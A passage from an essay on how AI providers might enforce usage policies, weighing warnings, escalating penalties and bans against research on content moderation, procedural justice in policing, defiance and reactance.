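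The best evidence on official warnings comes from Facebook. Its software scores each comment on how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments above one score, so that readers see them only if they change a setting. It deletes comments above a higher score and warns the users who wrote them. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses data on 412 million comments to compare users whose comments scored just above a threshold with users whose comments scored just below it. The comments were nearly identical, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to Facebook's response.

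For people with no recent violations, deletion and a warning reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by about half, or 0.12 per user, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. Warned users also commented less at first but soon returned to their usual activity, while the fall in rule-breaking lasted at least four weeks.

People with one recent violation received a 24-hour suspension as well as a warning. Their later violations also fell, by 0.11 in the week after the suspension and 0.28 over four weeks, compared with 0.12 and 0.19 for first offenders. This shows that an automatic, fairly mild response can still reduce violations by people who have offended before. The study doesn't show whether suspending people works better than warning them, because the estimates for repeat offenders are much less certain and the two groups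 contain different people.

Hiding comments had no detectable effect on their authors. This fits the earlier argument about silent restrictions, but Facebook hides milder comments than it deletes, so the difference between the effects of hiding and deleting may have other causes.

Some of the benefit of deleting comments on Facebook would not carry over to a chatbot. In short threads, deleting a comment also led other participants to break fewer rules, presumably because they had nobody left to argue with. A private conversation with an AI model has no other participants.

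### Starting mild and escalating

A provider can use both warnings and bans by applying them in order. The best-known version of this idea is the enforcement pyramid, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out for government regulation of businesses in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator starts at the base of the pyramid with persuasion, and most cases end there. If the business doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or revokes the business's licence. If the business starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

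Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that a regulator cannot tell in advance whether a business wants to comply or is calculating what it can get away with. A regulator that starts with punishment may lose the goodwill of the first kind, while the second kind will exploit one that only persuades. Starting with mild measures and escalating lets each business show which kind it is. The threat of harsher penalties also makes early persuasion more effective, because both sides know what comes next.

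OpenAI escalates in much the same way, from refusals to warnings, suspensions and bans. But escalation only works if the provider recognises repeat offenders, because otherwise a determined offender can keep getting first warnings indefinitely.

Meta moved towards the pyramid in 2023. Facebook counts violations as strikes, and users had long complained of landing in "Facebook jail" without knowing why. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says that it and many civil society groups had raised concerns that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque. Under the new system, according to Silicon Republic, users with up to six strikes face only minor restrictions, such as being blocked from posting in groups, and heavier penalties begin at the seventh. Meta argued that this would guide well-meaning users while still removing those determined to break the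 rules.

Meta later added a course that lets people erase a first strike. The Washington Times (2024) reports that users can take the course again after a year without another violation, but that it does not cover serious offences such as sexual exploitation. YouTube has offered a similar option since 2023. If a creator takes a short course after a first warning, the warning expires after 90 days unless they break the same policy again in that time.

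The main figure in favour of leniency comes from Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023), which reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. Meta took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation.

The figure doesn't establish that. People with few strikes are mostly people who seldom break the rules, and many of them would have gone 60 days without a violation anyway. In the Facebook comment study, users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 further interventions in a week, so at most 23% of them had any. At least 77% had none, and most of those users had received no warning. A week is much shorter than 60 days, but the comparison shows that a high rate of good behaviour proves little on its own. Meta can also count only the violations it detects.

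The same problem affects claims about training. Social Media Today reports Meta's finding that creators who took a course on the rules were less likely to break the policy again, but the people who choose to take it are probably the ones who most want to follow the rules. A company could test whether the course reduces repeat violations by offering it to a random half of first offenders and comparing everyone in that half with everyone in the other.

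Whatever the reason they stopped, about 80% of these users needed no harsher penalty than the one they got. If Meta had banned them all after their first few strikes, it would have lost about four users who were not going to reoffend in the next two months for every one who was.

### Whether warnings teach offenders where the line is

A common objection to warnings is that they give committed offenders useful information. A scammer who receives one learns that the provider has noticed, and roughly what it noticed, and still has a working account to try something else with.

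The Twitter experiment offers some evidence of this. Users edited 22% of the replies that triggered a prompt. In a sample of 100 edited replies, Katsaros and colleagues found that 37 had become less offensive, 3 had become more offensive, and 18 had a swear word disguised. Applied to all prompted replies, those proportions mean that users toned down about 8% and disguised a swear word in about 4%. They deleted another 9%, so the prompt led to improvement roughly four times as often as to disguise. But the software that chose which replies to flag also counted the offensive ones, so if it missed the disguised swear words, the true fall in offensive replies was smaller than the measured 6.4%.

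The people in these experiments were mostly ordinary users who were angry. Committed offenders have more reason to use the information in a warning, and none of the experiments followed people who were systematically probing an AI provider's limits. But someone with twenty accounts who loses one to a ban learns much the same as someone who gets a warning. A warning also gives the offender more time on the same account, but they gain little from it if the provider keeps refusing the harmful requests and watches the account more closely.

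Providers can also limit what a warning reveals. A warning that names the next penalty and the rule a user appears to have broken informs ordinary users without helping scammers much, because the rules are already public. Describing the signal that triggered the warning could tell scammers a great deal.

### When to ban at the first offence

Giving someone a second chance is a gamble. Let r be the chance that a flagged user will go on to cause harm if the provider only warns them, H the harm they would cause, and L the loss from banning someone who would have caused none. If a ban actually prevents the harm, banning at once is the better choice when

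r × H > (1 − r) × L

If one flagged user in five would go on to cause harm, an immediate ban makes sense only if that harm is more than four times as bad as losing a user who would have complied. For spam, insults or a borderline request for adult fiction, the harm usually isn't that bad. Unreliable detection strengthens the case for warning first, because flagging innocent users lowers the share of flagged users who would cause harm.

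Some harms are so grave and irreversible that an immediate ban is justified even when r is small. At r = 0.02, H has to be more than 49 times L, a condition easily met by help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, the production of child sexual abuse material or the planning of a violent attack. Meta's otherwise lenient system still acts immediately against terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking and several other serious violations, and it removes accounts in severe cases.

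An immediate ban can also be right when the harm is moderate but repetition is nearly certain. If an account exists only to run a scam, r may be 0.95, and the ban is worthwhile if H exceeds about a twentieth of L. Anthropic's bans on organised fraud and surveillance operations fit this description.

The choice between warning and excluding a user should depend on more than the subject of the request. Prichard's trials and the Google study suggest that some people who look for sexual material involving children, or something close to it, will turn back at a warning. Google's search engine had already filtered out the illegal results, so warning people instead of excluding them had little downside. Similarly, an AI provider that has refused an ambiguous request may do more good with a warning and a link to confidential help than by excluding the user. But someone who uploads known abuse images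 has already committed an offence, which US law requires the provider to report, and there is little reason to leave the account open.

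## Fair treatment and voluntary compliance

The threat of punishment mainly deters people who expect to get caught. Tom Tyler, a social psychologist and law professor at Yale, argues that people also obey because they think the authority has a right to set the rules. If he is right, a provider that enforces its policy in ways users find unfair could lose voluntary compliance.

### From fair treatment to obedience

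The theory begins with how an authority treats people. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, list four things that people look for:

- Voice: they can give their side of the story.
- Neutrality: the authority applies its rules consistently and explains them.
- Respect: it treats them politely and with dignity.
- Trustworthy motives: it seems sincerely concerned about their needs.

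Together these make up procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes and communicates a decision, apart from the outcome. According to Tyler, people who experience it are more likely to see the authority as legitimate, meaning they feel they ought to obey it. They then follow the rules even when nobody is watching. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) gives everyday mask-wearing as a case where this matters, because a government cannot monitor everyone and coercion fails without monitoring.

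Becker's comparison can include this sense of obligation as an extra cost of offending, M:

offend if B > p × C + M

Unlike the threat of a ban, M does not depend on the chance of detection. If M were above 20, even the user with the throwaway account, who gains 20 from a forbidden request, would comply without any enforcement.

Harsher enforcement could also backfire by lowering M. Suppose the user with the valuable account (B = 20, C = 200) faces a 5% chance of a ban and has an M of 12. The expected penalty plus M is 0.05 × 200 + 12 = 22, which exceeds B, so the user complies. The provider then lowers its threshold, which raises the chance of a ban to 8%, but the user finds the new enforcement so arbitrary that M falls to 3. The total is now 0.08 × 200 + 3 = 19, which is less than B, so the user breaks the rule. These numbers are invented, and we need evidence on whether treatment changes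 M and by how much.

Tyler's explanation of why fair treatment matters raises a problem for AI companies. He thinks fair treatment shows people that they are valued members of a group, which makes them want to follow its rules. Outsiders can't show them this, so people care more about the outcome when dealing with outsiders. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that a private platform lacks the standing of a state and that its users may not feel they belong to a community. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone probably feels even less sense of belonging than someone on Twitter.

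Posch concluded, in a thesis based partly on randomised experiments, that fair treatment works through people's sense of personal power rather than their social identity. If that is correct, fair treatment might work even when users don't feel they belong to a group, and a real chance to contest a decision could matter more than a friendly tone.

A fair procedure is also different from a fair rule. A provider can apply a pointless rule politely and consistently, or enforce a sensible one with an unexplained ban. Tyler's theory is mostly about procedure, and its central finding is that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair.

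### What surveys and early evaluations found

Surveys consistently support the theory. Nagin and the criminologist Cody Telep reviewed this research in a 2017 exchange in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13). People who thought the police treated citizens fairly also tended to see the police as legitimate. With a few exceptions, people who saw the police as legitimate were more likely to obey the law.

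But most of these surveys questioned people only once, and even the few that questioned the same people again, including Tyler's, did not vary how people were treated. Someone raised to respect authority may both judge officers kindly and break fewer laws. Someone who offends often will meet the police in worse circumstances and may think less of them as a result. Either would produce the same survey pattern, even if fair treatment had no effect on behaviour.

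In *Legitimacy in Policing*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013) found 41 evaluations of police programmes that aimed to increase legitimacy or used at least one element of procedural justice. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours the programme, and a range that includes 1 means the difference could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Number of results | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
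|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with and confidence in police | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 1.99 |
| Compliance and cooperation with police | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13 to 2.32 |
| Perceived legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85 to 2.95 |
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |

The programmes clearly made people happier with the police, but their effect on legitimacy, the theory's explanation for obedience, was too uncertain to establish. Complying and cooperating with an officer is also different from obeying the law afterwards. The ten results for reoffending showed no effect on average (a standardised difference of 0.03, with a range from −0.05 to 0.11).

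Sixteen other results measured whether people became victims of crime again, and these did show a fall. But at least half came from studies that only compared a place before and after a programme, so other changes there could explain the fall. Only four of the 30 documents in the analysis described randomised experiments. Many of the programmes were also broad community policing schemes that put more officers on foot or created new task forces, so it is hard to credit the results to fairness.

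### Polite traffic stops in three countries

The most direct tests come from road policing, where officers make so many similar stops that researchers can vary what they say. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) describes the first of these trials, in Queensland, Australia. Police there stop drivers at random at roadblocks to test their breath. The usual test took less than 20 seconds. At 30 of the 60 roadblocks in the trial, chosen at random, officers instead followed a script. They told drivers that the stop was random, explained their concern about the harm from drink-driving, asked for drivers' views on preventing crime, and thanked them for their time.

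Drivers rated the scripted stops as fairer. According to CrimeSolutions, 17.4% of drivers at the scripted roadblocks later said the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% at the others. For views on drinking and driving, the figures were 18% and 15%. The survey didn't measure whether these views had changed for the better or for the worse, and drivers returned only 13.2% of the questionnaires.

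The effect on compliance was tiny, at 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one driver at random from each kind of roadblock, the driver from the scripted one would report more compliance about 52% of the time. Compliance meant doing what the officer asked during the stop, and drivers reported it themselves, so the trial cannot show whether the scripted roadblocks reduced drunk driving.

Drivers who passed the breath test in Queensland were free to leave. A trial in Adana, Turkey, is closer to AI enforcement because the drivers had broken a rule and received a penalty. Police stopped 500 speeding drivers and randomly assigned them to officers who behaved as usual or to officers who followed a script. The scripted officers explained how many people are killed or injured on local roads, let drivers account for their speed, and still gave them a ticket. Researchers interviewed 458 drivers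 on the spot, so the trial largely avoided Queensland's problem with missing replies.

The drivers who heard the script viewed the encounter more favourably, but their general opinion of the police did not detectably improve. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective" for that reason. A considerate suspension notice might similarly make users view the notice more favourably without making them feel more obliged to follow the usage policy.

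In Scotland, the same idea appears to have done slight harm. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, randomly assigned the country's 20 road policing units either to carry on as usual or to add messages about fairness to each stop and hand out a leaflet. Drivers' ratings of the stops rose over the campaign in the units that carried on as usual but not in the units that added the messages, which ended up with lower ratings. Perceived legitimacy did not change. Only 6.6% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and the differences in ratings were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

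Scottish officers were already doing much of what the programme asked. They explained the reason for a stop, tried to reassure nervous drivers and adapted to each driver. On every measure of the encounter, at least 80% of drivers answered positively. Adding prescribed messages could not improve much and may have got in the way. The Queensland police had far more room to improve because they were starting from a 20-second test.

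AI enforcement probably resembles the Queensland case more than the Scottish one, because an automated notice that gives no specific reason is abrupt, and users could notice even a modest improvement. But the Scottish result is a reason not to add phrases about fairness to a process that hasn't otherwise changed.

### Training police in high-crime places

None of the roadside trials tracked whether drivers later broke the law, although researchers did this for men arrested in a well-known Milwaukee experiment on domestic violence. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) measured crime itself in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They randomly assigned 28 officers and 120 small high-crime areas in three American cities to two groups. Officers in one group took an intensive five-day course in procedural justice before patrolling their areas, while officers in the other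 patrolled without it. The trial lasted about nine months in each city.

Observers found that the trained officers behaved more fairly. These officers also made far fewer arrests, and residents of their areas were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. Crime incidents fell by 14% relative to areas with untrained officers.

This is the best evidence that fairer enforcement can reduce offending, but it does not confirm Tyler's explanation. Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in how procedurally fair or legitimate residents thought the police were. If crime fell because people felt more obliged to obey, the surveys should have shown some sign of it. They may have missed it because they covered households in the area, not specifically the people officers had stopped. The training may also have changed how officers worked in a way that reduced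 crime without affecting anyone's sense of obligation. With only 28 officers, a few unusually good or bad ones could have noticeably influenced the results.

The fall in arrests is relevant to harshness, even if the explanation remains unclear, because officers in these areas who punished less did not see more crime. However, the trained and untrained officers both patrolled intensively, so the trial shows that police could be gentler while keeping up a visible presence, but not that they could also watch less.

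### Does fairness cause compliance?

Telep, who worked on the hot-spot trial, had earlier written the best-known critique of the theory with Nagin. They accept that perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but argue that researchers have not shown that an authority can increase compliance by treating people more fairly. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* makes the same distinction, describing three decades of convincing evidence for the correlation but little evidence for the causal claim behind police reform.

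In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) argue that people form their opinion of the police over a lifetime, under the influence of family, community, culture and history, so one courteous conversation at the roadside can do little to change it. They therefore reject the view that the problem is a shortage of randomised trials. The results from Adana, published before their article, fit this argument well.

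Nagin and Telep also doubt that fair treatment would prevent crimes such as assault and theft, because the legitimacy of the laws against them does not depend on the police. Nearly everyone, including many of the people who commit these crimes, already agrees that they are wrong. Nagin and Telep still support treating people fairly for its own sake, but with more modest expectations about its effect on crime.

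In his 2017 reply, Tyler agreed that little research on policing had examined whether procedural justice affects compliance through legitimacy. But he pointed to large bodies of research in social psychology and management that make it plausible that police can learn to act more fairly, that people will notice, and that they will cooperate more. He thought this was enough to begin reforms. Nagin and Telep answered that he and they now disagreed mainly about what to tell policymakers. They thought policymakers should be told plainly that the evidence is weak.

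In Posch's experiments, fair treatment caused people to see the police as more legitimate, which answers part of the objection. But apart from the data from the Scottish trial, the participants were people in the US and the UK recruited through online survey sites. Such experiments are better at showing how people form a judgement than who later breaks the law.

Since the critique, the hot-spot trial has weakened the claim that nobody has linked fairer policing to less crime, but it has left the doubts about legitimacy largely unresolved. There is reasonable evidence that fair treatment improves people's opinion of the encounter, though the Scottish trial shows that this does not always happen. The evidence that a better opinion of the encounter leads to a lasting sense of obligation is much weaker, and an AI provider would need that effect to reduce misuse it cannot see.

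Nagin and Telep's argument about lifetime influences may apply less to AI companies. Most people have known their local police for decades, directly or through others, but have had an account with an AI provider for a few years at most. For many users, a first warning or suspension will be the only time they have dealt with the company as an authority. It could affect their opinion of the company more than a traffic stop affects their opinion of the police, but the police trials can't show whether it does.

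### Twitter users who had to delete a post

Katsaros and colleagues tested the theory on Twitter users who had broken the platform's rules on hateful conduct, abuse, or promoting suicide and self-harm within the previous 30 days. Twitter had locked these users out until they acknowledged the violation and deleted the tweet. Twitter showed the researchers' survey invitation to 186,405 accounts in mainly English-speaking countries, and 10,487 people started the survey.

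When asked why they had posted the tweet, about a third of these users said they thought it was appropriate, 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else, and only 1.6% said they wanted to hurt someone. People have a reason to understate malice, but the answers suggest that many were ordinary users who broke the rules without meaning harm. Fair treatment has the best chance of persuading such users to follow the rules.

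Survey respondents rated how far they agreed that Twitter's process was fair. They also rated seven statements about elements of procedural justice, including whether Twitter had explained its decision, considered their point of view and treated them with respect. Scores were low. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.63 for considering the user's point of view and 2.51 for respect.

The researchers then counted the violations Twitter recorded over the next 90 days. Of the respondents, 22% broke a rule again. Those who felt more fairly treated were less likely to do so when the researchers accounted for earlier violations. Each additional point on the five-point fairness scale was associated with a drop of about 2.8 percentage points in the chance of another violation, while each earlier violation was associated with a rise of about 3.9 points.

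Whether users agreed with Twitter's decision made no detectable difference to reoffending once the researchers accounted for how fair users thought the procedure was. This fits Tyler's theory, which predicts that users who think a decision was wrong can still follow the rules afterwards if they think the company reached it fairly. Respect had the strongest connection to users' overall sense of fairness, although no one at Twitter had spoken to them. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that the silence may have felt disrespectful.

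The relationship is weak, however. Perceived fairness, agreement with the decision and past violations together explained only 3% of the variation in who reoffended. The study also has the same problem as the surveys of police. Someone who intends to post more abuse may call the process unfair because they resent the rule, and would have reoffended however Twitter treated them. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw causal conclusions, but they also write that procedural justice "is effective in online platform environments", a causal claim their data do not support. Studies of explanations for removed posts, covered later, test one part of fair treatment more directly.

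Other limitations could bias the result in either direction. Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, and Twitter could not invite anyone whose account it had already closed. Users who left Twitter in annoyance would have no further violations on record, so they would look as if they had started following the rules. Their departure would hide some of the damage done by unfair treatment and would not reduce abuse on the sites they moved to. Twitter also paid for most of the study, and two of the researchers were working for it as part-time advisers.

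Even if the whole relationship were causal, raising a provider's average fairness score by a full point, which would be a large improvement, would only reduce repeat violations from 22% to about 19%. That is still worthwhile on a service with millions of users, especially if it costs little. But the Twitter users could return as soon as they deleted one post. The study did not examine how people respond to a permanent ban, which may not feel fair even if the company words it politely.

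### When users reject the rule itself

The Twitter survey also found that people who cared most about speaking freely on the service were more likely to break the rules again, while those who cared most about feeling safe there were less likely to. Both relationships were about as strong as the one with fairness. A provider can improve its procedures but has much less influence over what its users value.

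Users may reject a rule that Anthropic announced in October 2026, however fairly the company enforces it. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, reports that from 12 November users may not subject Claude to "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". Anthropic says the rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. Claude's ability to end an abusive conversation remains the main means of enforcement.

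Anthropic's usage policy had described its purpose as preventing real-world harm and promoting responsible use. The new rule seems to protect the model as well, and Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status. People who are sure that a chatbot cannot suffer will think that breaking the rule harms no one. A polite warning and a proper appeal would not change their minds, but might reassure users who worry about where the company draws the line between frustration and cruelty. Many people could share that worry. *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* (Caswell, 2026) cites research that one in three Americans swear at chatbots.

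Complaints about the rule against insulting Claude are not evidence that enforcement increases misuse. Insulting Claude counts as misuse only if Claude can be harmed, which is disputed. Users who think the rule is silly may still obey the rules against fraud.

Nagin and Telep's argument about assault and theft also applies to serious misuse of AI, because few people need persuading that it is wrong to defraud pensioners or create sexual images of children. Most people who do these things know that others condemn them, and more considerate treatment by the provider is unlikely to stop them. Fair treatment probably has more effect on compliance with rules that users find debatable or had not understood, and much of that rule-breaking harms nobody.

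A provider also reduces total misuse more by persuading users that a rule is right than by persuading them that the company deserves to be obeyed. If someone refrains from making a fake nude of a classmate out of respect for OpenAI's authority, that reason doesn't apply when they use another company's service or run an open-weight model at home. Someone who understands why the rule exists will refrain there too.

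## When punishment provokes more offending

Unfair enforcement can weaken a user's reasons for obeying the rules. It may also provoke what criminologists call defiance, in which the user breaks the rules to get back at whoever punished them.

### The conditions for defiance

By the early 1990s, studies of punishment had contradictory results. Some offenders stopped after a penalty, some carried on as before and some got worse. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, proposed a theory of when each happens. He defined defiance as a net increase in how many people offend, how often or how seriously, "caused by a proud, shameless reaction to the administration of a criminal sanction" (quoted in Bouffard and Piquero, 2010, *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*).

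Four conditions have to hold at once:

- The offender thinks the penalty is unfair.
- The offender has weak ties to the punisher or to the community the punisher represents.
- The offender feels that the penalty condemns them as a person, and not just what they did.
- The offender refuses to acknowledge the shame that the penalty has caused.

Shame is central to the theory. A penalty threatens people's standing with others, and those who value that standing may accept the shame and try not to repeat the offence. Those with little standing to protect may turn the shame into anger at the punisher, and offending again becomes a matter of pride. For people who think a penalty is unfair, Sherman expected these results:

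| | Accepts the shame | Denies the shame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | Deterrence | No effect |
| Weak ties | No effect, or possibly deterrence | Defiance |

In Becker's comparison, defiance raises the benefit of the offence. Suppose a user would gain 8 from a forbidden request and faces an expected penalty of 10. The user complies even without feeling obliged to the company. If resentment makes breaking the rule more satisfying and adds 5 to the benefit, the total is 13 and the user goes ahead. Some evidence suggests that people think this way. In a study of corporate crime that Bouffard and Piquero cite, people counted the chance to challenge a law they thought unfair as one of the benefits of breaking it.

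Sherman also pointed out that a penalty can make the punished person less obedient while making the wider community more obedient. A ban could therefore provoke the banned user and still reduce misuse overall, if enough other users know about it.

### How the conditions apply to AI users

AI enforcement probably often meets the condition of unfairness, because monitors produce many false positives. Ties to the punisher are usually weak too, since most chatbot users are just customers. Someone with years of saved work has more to lose, but may feel no more attached to the company.

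A user is more likely to feel stigmatized by a ban for planning violence or seeking child abuse material, which marks them as dangerous, than by a refusal, which only rejects a request. Even then, other people seldom find out about the ban unless the provider tells the police or the account belongs to an employer.

The theory applies only to people who feel shame and deny it, which rules out many of the worst offenders. A scammer with twenty accounts, for example, is likely to treat a ban as a business expense rather than feel ashamed. The theory better fits someone who half knows that a request was wrong, loses their account without an explanation and becomes indignant. That person is more likely to be an ordinary user or someone testing limits than a committed offender.

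Sherman's definition of defiance covers offending against the community that imposed the penalty. A defiant user might therefore flood the service with forbidden requests or insult the model, though neither is necessarily misuse.

### The Milwaukee experiment

The best-known evidence for defiance comes from police responses to domestic violence. In the early 1980s, an experiment in Minneapolis found that suspects were less likely to reoffend over the next six months if police arrested them than if police sent them away or tried to reconcile them with their partners. Many American states then made arrest mandatory, and the US government paid for further experiments in other cities.

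One of these took place in Milwaukee between April 1987 and August 1988 and covered 1,200 cases of minor domestic assault, almost all with male suspects. In each case, police were randomly assigned to warn the suspect, arrest and hold him for about three hours, or arrest and hold him for about eleven.

Sherman and Smith (1992), in *Crime, Punishment, and Stake in Conformity*, found that arrest did not reduce repeat violence overall. It increased repeat violence among unemployed and unmarried suspects but deterred it among those with a job and a wife. They argued that only the men with a job and a wife had something to lose from another arrest.

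*Policing Domestic Violence 1967–2017* (Sherman, 2018) reports a similar difference between employed and unemployed suspects in Miami. The pattern was the same in Omaha, but the sample was too small to establish it. In Milwaukee, 24 years later, unemployed men whom police had arrested were still committing more domestic violence than those whom police had warned.

Because the experiment assigned arrests at random, the unemployed men who were arrested should have been no more violent beforehand than those who were warned. The arrest therefore probably caused the difference. It is less clear that unemployment was the reason, because unemployed men also differed from employed men in ways the experiment did not control.

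In *The Preventive Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence*, Maxwell, Garner and Fagan pooled 4,032 cases from five of the follow-up experiments and found that arrest modestly reduced further offences against the same victim, by a similar amount in every city. Arrest could still have led a minority to offend more, but the average would not show this.

### Fair and unfair arrests

In *Do Fair Procedures Matter?* (1997), Paternoster, Bachman, Sherman and colleagues reanalyzed the Milwaukee data to test whether the way police carried out an arrest affected later violence. They compared 346 men warned by police with 479 men arrested. Shortly after booking, interviewers had asked the arrested men whether officers had listened to their side, whether officers had also listened to the victim, and whether the men had expected to be arrested. The researchers combined the answers into a fairness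 score, then counted later reports of violence to a domestic violence hotline.

For an otherwise average man, their estimates work out as follows:

| Police response | Expected further reports per year |
|---|---|
| Warning | 0.55 |
| Arrest, highest fairness score | 0.48 |
| Arrest, lowest fairness score | 0.77 |

Suspects who thought their arrest was fair differed so little in violence from those who were only warned that the difference could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between that group and suspects who thought their arrest was unfair. This suggests that arrest increased violence only when the suspect thought the police had treated him unfairly.

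However, the experiment randomized only whether police made an arrest, not how fairly they behaved. As with the Twitter users who had to delete a post, the men most likely to reoffend may also have been the quickest to call their treatment unfair. Paternoster and colleagues controlled for earlier violence, which predicted later violence far better than fairness did, but acknowledged that they could not rule out other differences between the men. They also left out about a third of the arrested men, who had answered too few questions. Parts of the fairness score are also doubtful. For example, a man scored higher for fairness if he had expected to be arrested, but he may have expected it because he knew he had seriously hurt someone or because he had a low opinion of the police.

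The link between fairness and later violence was about as strong for men without jobs or wives as for the others, which also conflicts with part of Sherman's theory. If weak ties are necessary for defiance, unfair treatment should increase violence most among men without jobs or wives. But work and marriage are ties to society in general, and a married man with a steady job can still feel alienated from the police.

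The two readings have different practical consequences for an AI provider. A provider doesn't know which users are unemployed or unmarried, and shouldn't base penalties on that even if it did. But it can let users give their side before they lose an account.

### Later tests of the theory

Bouffard and Piquero made the first attempt to test all four of Sherman's conditions together. They used records and interviews from a long-running study of men born in Philadelphia in 1945. For 212 men with a police record, they knew how each man remembered his first encounter with the police and whether he had another. They treated dropping out of high school as a sign of weak ties. They counted a man as denying shame if he said he had feared nothing after the encounter, not even the reactions of family and friends.

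| How the man saw the first encounter | Number of men | Had further police contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 109 | 52% |
| Unfair, finished high school | 57 | 61% |
| Unfair, dropped out, accepted shame | 34 | 79% |
| Unfair, dropped out, denied shame | 12 | 67% |

Sherman's theory predicts the most offending among the men in the bottom row. But Bouffard and Piquero found that, after accounting for race, IQ, earlier misbehaviour and age at the first encounter, these men were no more likely to offend again than those who thought their treatment was fair. With only 12 men in the group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The result for the men who accepted shame is a bigger problem for the theory. Sherman expected the penalty to deter them or have no effect, yet their odds of further police contact were almost three times those of the men who felt fairly treated.

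This suggests that denying shame matters less than Sherman thought, and that a sense of unfairness combined with weak ties is enough for punishment to provoke more offending. The second point is uncertain because the top row includes both high school graduates and men who dropped out but felt fairly treated. The high rates in the lower rows may therefore have more to do with dropping out than with unfairness.

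Other studies cover only parts of the theory. Bouffard and Piquero describe earlier research in which observers accompanied police officers. When officers were confrontational or used force, people were more likely to swear at them, refuse to cooperate or fight back. These reactions are defiance in the everyday sense, but the research doesn't show what those people did in the following months. A study in Richmond, Virginia, found only weak evidence that respectful officers got more compliance on the spot, while a repeat of it in Indianapolis and St Petersburg, Florida, found stronger evidence.

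The domestic violence experiments support the claim that the same penalty can deter some people and provoke others. Braithwaite (2018), who helped devise the enforcement pyramid, goes further and argues that defiance outweighs deterrence in most circumstances. The experiments do not support that broader claim, since arrest slightly reduced reoffending on average.

### Reactance

People can also resist a restriction without feeling ashamed or wronged. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that when people believe someone has taken away or threatened one of their freedoms, they feel an urge to get it back, which he called reactance. The more important the freedom is to them, the stronger the urge.

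Defiance is a response to a penalty, but reactance can begin as soon as a model declines a request, even if the user has broken no rule. A novelist may want a murder scene more after a model needlessly refuses to help with it. Users who think the rule behind a refusal is sensible may also react this way.

Defiance and reactance can also lead to different behaviour. A defiant user breaks rules because of the punishment, while a user who feels reactance wants the lost freedom back and can often regain it harmlessly by rewording the request, posting more once a suspension ends or using another service. Reactance is therefore less likely to lead to misuse, though it is probably much more common among AI users than defiance.

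### Users returning from suspension

In *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute what happened on Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site, to reactance. Zhihu temporarily bans users who post adverts, abuse or other forbidden content. The bans in the study lasted from one day to two weeks, so they are closer to an AI provider's suspensions than to its permanent bans.

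The sample contained 34,258 active users, of whom Zhihu suspended 7,376 between September 2020 and January 2021. The researchers compared the change in each user's activity after a first suspension with the change among users it had not suspended. In an early version of the study, *Social Media Moderations, User Ban, and Content Generation* (2022), suspended users wrote about 13% more answers per week after they returned, although the estimate was only 2% with one statistical method. The increase was no longer detectable by the seventh week.

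This effect is small. The average user in the sample wrote 0.63 answers a week, so a 13% increase is about half an extra answer over six weeks. *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (2026), a university summary from the Mitch Daniels School of Management, reports 12.7 extra answers over that period, but the figure is probably a percentage.

Writing more answers isn't misuse, but it is worrying that the answers became shorter and more negative, and that the published study found their content became less appropriate. These changes could reflect anger at the suspension. Some of the extra posting could also be a backlog from that period, though a backlog would be unlikely to last six weeks.

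By contrast, users whom Zhihu had recognised with a badge or by recommending their answers posted less inappropriate content and wrote better answers after a suspension. This fits Sherman's idea that people's ties to the punisher affect how they respond to punishment. But Zhihu did not hand out badges at random, and people who earn them probably care more about the site's rules to begin with.

The reaction also weakened with repetition, and the changes in quantity and quality were much smaller by the third suspension. According to the summary, short, harsh bans worked better against spam than against harassment. That makes sense if spammers mainly want reach and don't take the penalty personally.

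### Users who lost their community

In June 2020, Reddit closed more than 2,000 communities for persistently breaking its rules on hate speech and other content. *Not Everyone Feels the Same* (Fan, Jang and Lee, 2025) followed 1,798 regular members of 15 of these communities. Each had posted at least three comments that software rated as highly toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away. The members kept their accounts, so the penalty fell on the group rather than the individual.

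The researchers compared the toxic share of each user's comments across Reddit in the three months before and after the closures. The share rose for 18.7% of users and fell for 81.3%, including 48.9% who posted no toxic comments afterwards.

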